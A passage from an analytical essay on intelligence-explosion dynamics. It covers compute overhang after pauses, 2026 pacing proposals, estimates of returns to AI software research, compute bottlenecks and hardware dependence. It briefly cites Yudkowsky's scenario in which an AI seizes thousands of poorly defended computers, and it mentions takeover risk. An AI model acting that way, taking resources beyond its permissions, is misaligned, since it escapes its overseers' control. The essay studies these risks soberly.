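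But demand for compute wouldn't vanish during a pause. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (2026), the asset manager Invesco sees a slowdown as a threat to the demand that comes from improving models, but expects wider adoption to keep total demand growing as existing abilities get cheaper. Suppliers also had unmet demand to work through in 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in May that makers of chips and other equipment had invested far too little to keep up. A pause would probably slow the growth of hardware without stopping it, and existing data centres would still be available for training when the pause ended.

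### The search for precedents

AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid catch-up driven by better inputs. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress didn't resume until the first jet-powered record in 1963. Jet engines had emerged during the Second World War and the years after it, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until the late 1950s. After the 1963 record, speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite get back to the old trend before progress stopped again.

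Optical cables show the expected pattern more clearly, with a pause and then a full catch-up, but the cause was technical. One new generation of cable needed three changes at once, while most had needed only one. Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcohol, lasted from 1920 to 1933. No good data survive on what alcohol cost to produce before and after, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

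The post concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if it resumed at all. Governments find it easier to extend a ban than to lift one, and often keep some restrictions when they do lift one. When biologists ended their temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, strict guidelines took its place. Investors and students may also have moved on to other fields by the time a ban ends.

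A reader of AI Impacts gave a good reason not to read too much into the lack of examples. In many technologies, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so a pause in that research leaves nothing to catch up with. AI's bottleneck may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Pauses with an outside cause are also rare, so a search can find few catch-ups even if they usually follow such pauses. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the US navy between the world wars came up as another possible case, but the navies of the other great powers didn't follow the same pattern. The precedents are evidence against treating a catch-up as the default, but they are little help in estimating how large one would be in an industry that spends most of its money on compute.

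### The pauses and proposals of 2026

The one pause of a large training run was far too short to test the argument. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI halted its biggest run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more safety tests, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. If compute triples every year, it grows by about 6.5% in three weeks, which is worth about one week of progress by the estimate above. Rivals also kept training, so training worldwide hardly slowed.

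That autumn, Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that companies should take long enough to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed laws that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

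The overhang argument is weaker against this kind of slowdown than against a ban. Developers would keep training models on new chips, so they would not build up a large stockpile to use all at once, and safety researchers could spend the extra time studying recent models. A slowdown in one country could still leave hardware for somebody else to exploit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants the slowdown to be accompanied by restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

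*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offers a more specific plan. AI companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the companies would move much of their compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, which isn't based on a real company's figures, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

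This plan weakens one of the standard replies to the overhang argument, because companies would keep using their chips and earning money from them. They would have good reason to keep buying chips, and could switch them back to research as soon as the cap ended. Going from 15% to 64% would multiply the compute for capabilities by about 4.3. If all of that went into larger training runs, the same equation implies a sudden gain equal to about five months of ordinary progress. Raising the cap in steps would spread out the gain. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

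## Can self-improvement continue on a fixed stock of hardware?

A cap on compute, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, won't hold AI back for long if AI-made software improvements can keep progress accelerating without new chips. That would be a software intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe a feedback loop in software as the classic form of an intelligence explosion. Fixed hardware is a simplification, since developers would probably keep buying chips, but it isolates what a seed AI could achieve through its own work.

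### Better software against harder research

Forethought illustrates the process with an AI that can do all of AI research by itself. At first the hardware can run only one copy, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. But the easiest improvements are gone, and the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two copies need three months. If the following one takes 18, the four copies need four and a half months. In that case progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

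Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The copies finish these in 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would end the pattern before then, though perhaps not before AI had improved enormously.

What separates the two cases is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before. Forethought expresses this with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles whenever the cumulative amount of research doubles. (A new ability counts as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many copies.) For software to double once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). It must grow by the same factor for the next doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Meanwhile the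 number of copies has doubled, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace, and this is the model's version of the self-improvement threshold. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 1.2, the second takes 10.7 months. If *r* is 0.7, it takes 16.2.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, if the first takes 1 month |
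|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

The starting speed can matter more than *r*. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 32-fold in 300 days. If *r* is 2 but the first doubling takes 12 months, the same improvement takes nearly three years. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that fully automating research might cut this to a month or two. So a takeoff could be fast for its first year even if *r* is below 1 and progress is already slowing.

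### What are the returns to software research?

One can estimate *r* before any AI does research alone by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, takes the efficiency of AI models to be growing by a factor of 2.51 a year and the staff of leading laboratories by a factor of 2.36. The ratio of the logarithms gives an *r* of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has brought slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

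Most of the other estimates come from Epoch AI. Forethought collected several of them, and Tadepalli lists a later one for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
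| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | |

These figures lean towards acceleration, but most of the ranges are wide, and the fields differ a good deal from research on frontier models. The computer vision estimate is also for the compute needed to train a model. The number of copies that fit on a cluster depends on the compute needed to run one, which may fall at a different rate.

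Forethought's best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4. This is higher than the figure for vision because new abilities, and improvements made after a model's main training, add to the efficiency gains. Each might as much as double *r*, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Later in 2025, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 40% less time.

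Much of the disagreement comes from the differing estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, which ranged from 3 times a year to 60. If research effort grows as fast as Tadepalli assumes, progress of 3 times a year implies an *r* of about 1.3, and Ho's guess of 10 times a year implies about 2.7. Nobody will know *r* precisely until there is better agreement on how fast software is improving.

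The value of *r* must also fall to zero eventually, because more research achieves nothing at the physical limit of what a given computer can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to lie just above the first AIs that can automate research, which will probably have used far more computation in training than a person's brain does while growing up. By the figures used earlier, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 500 times as much computation as a human childhood, so learning as efficiently as the brain would be worth about nine doublings of efficiency.

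Forethought concludes that an early seed is more likely to set off an explosion than a late one, because human researchers will have used up fewer of the improvements. Yudkowsky's crude seed from 1998 had an advantage for a similar reason.

### Research needs experiments as well as ideas

All of these estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly. If the added hardware made the discoveries possible, software progress might slow to a halt once the hardware stopped growing. Extra copies of an AI researcher wouldn't help much if they had to wait for hardware to test their ideas.

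Economists have a standard formula for production from two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. All three quantities equal 1 at the start. The number ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If it is above zero, labour can make up for a shortage of compute without limit. If it is below zero, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed

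α^(1/ρ) × K

With equal weights, this ceiling is 32 times the starting pace when ρ is −0.2 and four times when ρ is −0.5. The next table shows how quickly the pace approaches the ceiling.

| Growth in research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 4 |

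Even when ρ is zero and there is no ceiling, fixed compute makes an explosion harder. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by only about 41%, so the effective value of *r* is half what it would be if compute grew too. Forethought also halved its best guess for *r*, from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold for an explosion.

Epoch AI has argued that the ceiling would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson (2025) quotes and answers this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Epoch cites an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but a rough calculation gives something close to it. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software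 efficiency makes the next one 1.78 times harder, so the extra difficulty cancels the whole speed-up after three doublings, an eightfold improvement. In general, the number of doublings before this happens is *r* divided by the size of ρ, so a ρ of −0.2 would allow six doublings, a 64-fold improvement.

### Could the bottleneck be weak?

Davidson accepts that this is the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but thinks that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone on the staff were as good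 as the best person there, and the median answer was a factor of six.

Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones's explanation is that people need time to reorganise production around a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly has twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but after some years its managers find work for the extra people. Davidson suggests that fast AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks.

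His most important point is that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same cluster can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments could grow during an intelligence explosion even if the hardware doesn't. AIs could also plan experiments better, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, or work on scaffolds and prompts, which take little compute to test. Self-improvement could continue if even one of these routes avoided the compute bottleneck.

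Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. At ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress six times as fast as today. He considers any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible, which would rule out values of ρ below about −0.3. His judgment rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

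He also repeats an extreme example from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which AIs work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own thoughts instead of running the experiment. The example is meant to show that labour can in principle replace compute entirely. But AIs also need chips to think, and this method would use far more compute than running the network directly, so it would not help an AI with a fixed stock of hardware.

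Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He adds that the exact value makes little difference until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by about five orders of magnitude. The table suggests it matters somewhat sooner, since with a thousand times the labour the pace is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10% to 40%, counting only cases where effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

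In a comment on Davidson's post, Greenblatt objected to the formula itself, using the example of a world with today's computers and a single slow researcher called Bob. With the same formula and the same ρ, Bob could calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make his work only a few times faster. That is absurd, because the real AI industry is already far more than a few times faster than Bob. Because the formula treats its inputs alike, someone whose only computer was a man with an abacus could likewise conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

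The flaw is in the assumption that compute and labour start with equal weights. With ρ at −0.2, equal weights give a ceiling of 32, but the ceiling rises to 1,024 if compute has a weight of a quarter and falls to about 4 if compute has a weight of three quarters. The weight therefore matters as much as ρ, and there is some evidence that compute's weight is high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates its weight. A weight of two thirds on compute would give a ceiling of about 7.6 times today's pace, even with Davidson's more optimistic limit for ρ.

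### What the companies' own spending shows

Measuring substitution in AI research directly would be better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in compute per employee when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit.

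The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes a bottleneck unlikely. The second was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate differs because it counts experiments near the scale of the largest models, while the first counts raw compute. The same history can support both. Suppose salaries stay the same, the price of compute falls tenfold, the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, and a company now uses 100 times as much research compute per employee. In raw compute, a tenfold fall in price has led to a 100-fold rise in the quantity used per employee, which looks like very easy substitution. But an experiment at the frontier now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number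 per employee, so it hasn't substituted at all when compute is measured in frontier experiments.

The choice between the two estimates depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But some ideas have worked only on small models. Davidson replies that the number of frontier-scale experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. However, growing hardware may have sustained progress during those years by giving researchers new easy improvements to find at each scale, and these would stop appearing if hardware were fixed.

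The data can't settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no real figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was so different from the assumed one, it may well have changed over the decade too. The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling.

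Their theoretical result is firmer. If σ is below 1, self-improvement on fixed hardware can accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. But even if the pace has a ceiling, software could improve a great deal before the acceleration stops, and Davidson's case is mostly about that earlier stage.

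### The time it takes to train a successor

An AI that improves itself by training a successor has to wait for training to finish, which can take months for the largest models. New ideas would accumulate in the meantime. Forethought expects this to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times more efficient, developers could train the next model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable.

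Shortening the training runs makes each generation improve less, which lowers the effective value of *r*. This approach also depends on the better algorithms working on fixed hardware. If the most valuable ones need larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, shorter runs would lose some of the benefit.

A seed AI that edits only its scaffold, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, can avoid the wait, but its language model then limits how capable it can become.

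### Was the loop strong enough in 2026?

In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, used reports from AI companies to estimate whether AI's contribution had become self-sustaining. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies that a given percentage increase in research brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency. Self-improvement can therefore sustain itself only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

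The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the beginning of that period found no clear benefit from using AI for engineering, while Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

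The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high because it comes from the staff's own impressions. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the employees do, because it needs compute too.

But the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency is improving tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort is still tripling, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the reported fourfold gain would be enough. The survey's figures would still fall short, so the paper's negative conclusion seems more likely right than wrong.

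The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI's contribution probably grew. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had increased 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project, its 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The most recent points on the scale may therefore be worth much more than 9% each, and the paper doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

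It also describes how a real acceleration could die out. If AI can improve only part of the training process, progress looks rapid until the other parts limit it, as they did when AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's code. The improved part can also reach its own limit, since a program that already uses a chip at half its full speed can't become more than twice as fast. The paper calls such an episode a growth spurt, and predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check. Someone who measured *r* during a spurt might conclude that an explosion had begun.

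### Many copies or more abilities?

Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, argues that a single *r* hides an important distinction. If only the total amount of research effort counted, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. His model therefore divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary, some of which AI can't yet do at all.

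On fixed hardware, an AI can improve by becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does, or by learning to do more of them. If it only becomes more efficient, people remain the bottleneck on everything else. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same compute over more work, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion needs both kinds of improvement to outpace the rising difficulty of research, so Tadepalli calculates a separate value of *r* for each and requires both to exceed 1.

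For efficiency he gets the 1.07 mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For abilities he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets 3.45 for abilities, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency value is the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations.

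Both values exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure only reflects how widely the published inputs vary and is not the probability of an explosion. Better knowledge of one input, the rate of efficiency progress, would remove 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

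The model may be too favourable to an explosion for two reasons. First, it covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments and training, where the bottleneck is most likely to be. Second, METR's tasks have definite measures of success. If the research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked improves more slowly than the length of task an AI can finish, the figure for abilities is too high.

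In the model, a crude seed can gain little from being copied. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can replace one another, an AI that can do half of the tasks in AI research speeds up that research at most about sixfold, even with unlimited efficiency. An AI that can do 90% of them could raise the limit to about 370-fold. A seed below that level would gain more from learning the missing tasks than from any number of additional copies.

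## Does takeoff depend on what kind of hardware it runs on?

Most of the calculations so far measure hardware by one number, operations per second, as if any two machines with the same number would serve a self-improving AI equally well. The claim of a substrate-independent takeoff goes further. It holds that takeoff would follow much the same course on any general-purpose hardware of sufficient power. (A mind's substrate is the physical machinery it runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips.) This combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal:

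- Any general-purpose computer can run the same program.
- It can run that program at a useful speed.
- A self-improving program would develop in much the same way on each computer.

### Running the same program on another machine

A general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can imitate any other. Moving a seed AI to a different machine is therefore always possible in principle, but the imitation can be extremely slow.

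Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives an example from video games in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could play its games using emulators that took shortcuts and needed patches for some games. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to get it running in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, with 1,000 times the console's clock speed. Another program, which imitates every transistor of still older games, couldn't run *Pong* (1972) at full speed on the fastest computers of 2011.

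How hard it is to move a program to new hardware depends on how much of the old machine one has to copy. A builder who doesn't understand what the program does may have to imitate the old machine in detail instead of rewriting the program for the new one. Builders who use brute force in place of understanding could therefore end up tied to one kind of hardware. Today's neural networks mostly avoid this problem. Nobody fully understands their weights, but their arithmetic is simple enough to run on any chip that multiplies matrices quickly.

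Too little memory can also rule out a machine altogether. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes points out that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge a mind needs to do what people do. The chip is also probably too slow to work out the missing facts as needed.

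### Arithmetic, memory and communication

How fast a machine can run a program depends on how quickly it fetches data from memory as well as how quickly it does arithmetic. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher quoted by Byrnes, notes that a GPU of about 2022 could do around 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and performs two operations per weight to produce a token. The arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds, but fetching the weights takes 100 milliseconds. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed would run a single copy hardly any faster. It could still help a large group of copies that share each fetch, so operations per second is a better guide to the combined output of many copies than to the speed of one.

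Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, regards this as a basic physical constraint. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that a computer has to bring distant pieces of information together before it can combine them, and that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help less with moving data. This is why a chip's larger caches, which store data nearby, are slower than its smaller ones even though both use the same technology.

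The same problem appears between machines. When many computers train one model together, they have to keep exchanging updates, which normally requires very fast connections. Software can sometimes reduce this need. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, a method called DisTrO cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 857 without making the model worse (Clark, 2024). Sending a 5-gigabyte update over a 100-megabit connection takes almost seven minutes. With 857 times less data, it takes about half a second.

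If such methods work for much larger models, scattered computers could become useful for training, and the same stock of machines would provide a larger hardware overhang. In Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, an AI takes over thousands of poorly defended computers. It would need something like these methods to use them as one large machine.

### Can any substrate support the same intelligence?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that intelligence doesn't require biology. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that a system with that behaviour is an AI. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies to this objection that an AI needn't be an ordinary computer, because engineers could build a machine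 that uses the same quantum processes.

This is a good defence of the possibility of AI, but not of substrate independence. If Penrose were right, a seed AI would need special machinery, and the world's existing chips might provide no overhang. Most researchers reject his view of the brain, but even if AI is possible in some artificial system, it might not run on the hardware people already own.

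Chalmers also thinks human thought is unlikely to be close to the limits of what is physically possible. Yudkowsky has argued that a limit for minds on all substrates would have no reason to fall at the human level. That seems right, since people began building computers soon after evolution made them capable of it, when it hadn't yet produced the best possible brain. But a limit could be much lower on one kind of hardware than on another.

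Faster hardware doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence, either. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from one of intelligence, and compares what participants and outside observers would experience. Suppose a simulated society of researchers runs 1,000 times faster than before. People outside see it do 1,000 years of work in a year, while its members are no cleverer and notice only that the outside world has slowed down. According to *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog, Hutter wasn't sure that anything could be much more intelligent than a person, rather than just faster.

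The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The objection is fair for crude seeds, because speed can't supply an ability that a program lacks altogether. It is less persuasive for a program that can search. A faster chess program, for example, can look further ahead in the same amount of time and choose better moves.

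Chalmers gives an example in which hardware could decide whether a takeoff is explosive or slow, even though the AIs are equally good at designing more intelligent successors either way. Each AI spends two years of subjective time designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. If the hardware can't get any faster, each generation still brings a 10% gain but takes two calendar years, so intelligence needs about 15 years to double.

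Real hardware would fall in between. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers cases where each generation brings a larger improvement than the last but the time between generations can't shrink to zero. Growth could then become extremely fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. The shortest possible generation would depend partly on hardware, for example on how quickly a cluster can train a new model.

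### The hardware lottery

The available hardware also affects which AI methods people discover and take seriously. Computer scientists call it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it twice, and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But ordinary processors were designed to do many different things, mostly one after another, and were too slow at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. GPUs, which companies had developed for video games and other graphics, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two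 processor cores and four GPUs.

Besides suitable hardware, researchers also lacked good software and large collections of labelled images. Still, the example qualifies Sutton's argument that general methods win because they take advantage of growing computation. A method has to suit the particular kind of computation that is growing. If the video game industry had needed a different kind of chip, neural networks might have taken longer to succeed, and some other method might have looked like the best route to AI.

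The same thing may be happening to other ideas now. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, because those chips are highly specialised for matrix multiplication. It is hard to tell whether such a design would have succeeded on chips made for it. Few people try to make such chips, because developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30 million to $80 million at the beginning of this decade.

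Dependence on hardware would count against the claim that a self-improving program would develop in much the same way everywhere. An AI that tests its ideas on GPUs will tend to keep the ones that run well on GPUs. Each round of improvement could make its methods more dependent on those chips and less like the ones it would have found on other hardware. It could eventually design chips for a different method, but if manufacturing them takes years, a takeoff lasting months would be over before they arrived.

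A capable AI might overcome smaller differences between machines. When IBM announced its Blue Gene supercomputer in December 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that any "half-decent" seed AI should be able to adapt its software to Blue Gene without human-level intelligence or great computing power. He worried more that without such hardware, nobody could develop the seed's architecture or get the seed to the point of rewriting its own low-level code. The history of neural networks supports his worry. Researchers needed GPUs to show how well backpropagation worked, even though it is easy to move to a GPU once somebody has shown that it works.

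### Are chips running out of room to improve?

Dettmers draws a stronger conclusion from the physics of computation. He thinks GPUs stopped getting much better for their price around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time changes, such as moving from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and then 4 bits. There is little left to cut. He expects improvements in how chips work together in data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer close to physically optimal, so he thinks even a superintelligence could add little.

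He argues against runaway self-improvement by citing a general rule that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. The rule would also apply to a self-improving AI, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without pushing the frontier much further.

Dettmers' rule may well be true, but it doesn't exclude an explosion. Ho and colleagues' equation for capability follows the same pattern, with each equal step taking the same multiple of compute. Progress can still accelerate if each step helps the AI's research more than it raises the difficulty of the next. Dettmers doesn't estimate either effect, so his conclusion depends mostly on his judgement that chips and transformers have little room left to improve.

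He supports that judgement by arguing that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because if human brains were larger, pregnant women couldn't supply enough energy for both their own brain and the fetus's. That limit applies to animals that have to find food and bear children, whereas a data centre can use as much electricity as its owners can obtain.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU code at Together AI, thinks existing chips could be used much more fully. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply to the argument that AI progress is reaching the limits of hardware. He says leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also says the models available at the time were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the effect of newer clusters. Together AI sells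 computing services and has an interest in such optimism, but the low utilisation is a measurable fact.

Even so, the room for improvement Fu describes has a limit. With perfect software, a training run that uses 20% of the chips' capacity could become at most five times faster, and a model that runs at 5% could become at most 20 times faster. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, researchers gain that much from better methods every few years. Further improvements would have to come from algorithms that need fewer operations.

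The disagreement between Fu and Dettmers is also smaller than it seems. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers emphasised the cost of moving data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. These can be two descriptions of the same problem, because a chip's arithmetic units are idle until data reaches them. Software can reduce this idle time, but often only by rearranging the algorithm to suit the chip. If so, a self-improving AI's early gains would depend heavily on the hardware it ran on.

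### How much computation does a brain do?

The human brain achieves human-level intelligence on a very different substrate from computer chips, so it offers a rough check on how much hardware an AI might need. The most detailed estimates are in Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

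Byrnes prefers the low end. He thinks 10^14 synapses is the better count and one FLOP per signal is enough. He would also reduce the total, perhaps 100-fold, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip without imitating neurons. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. That is about what the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU of 2023, can deliver. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

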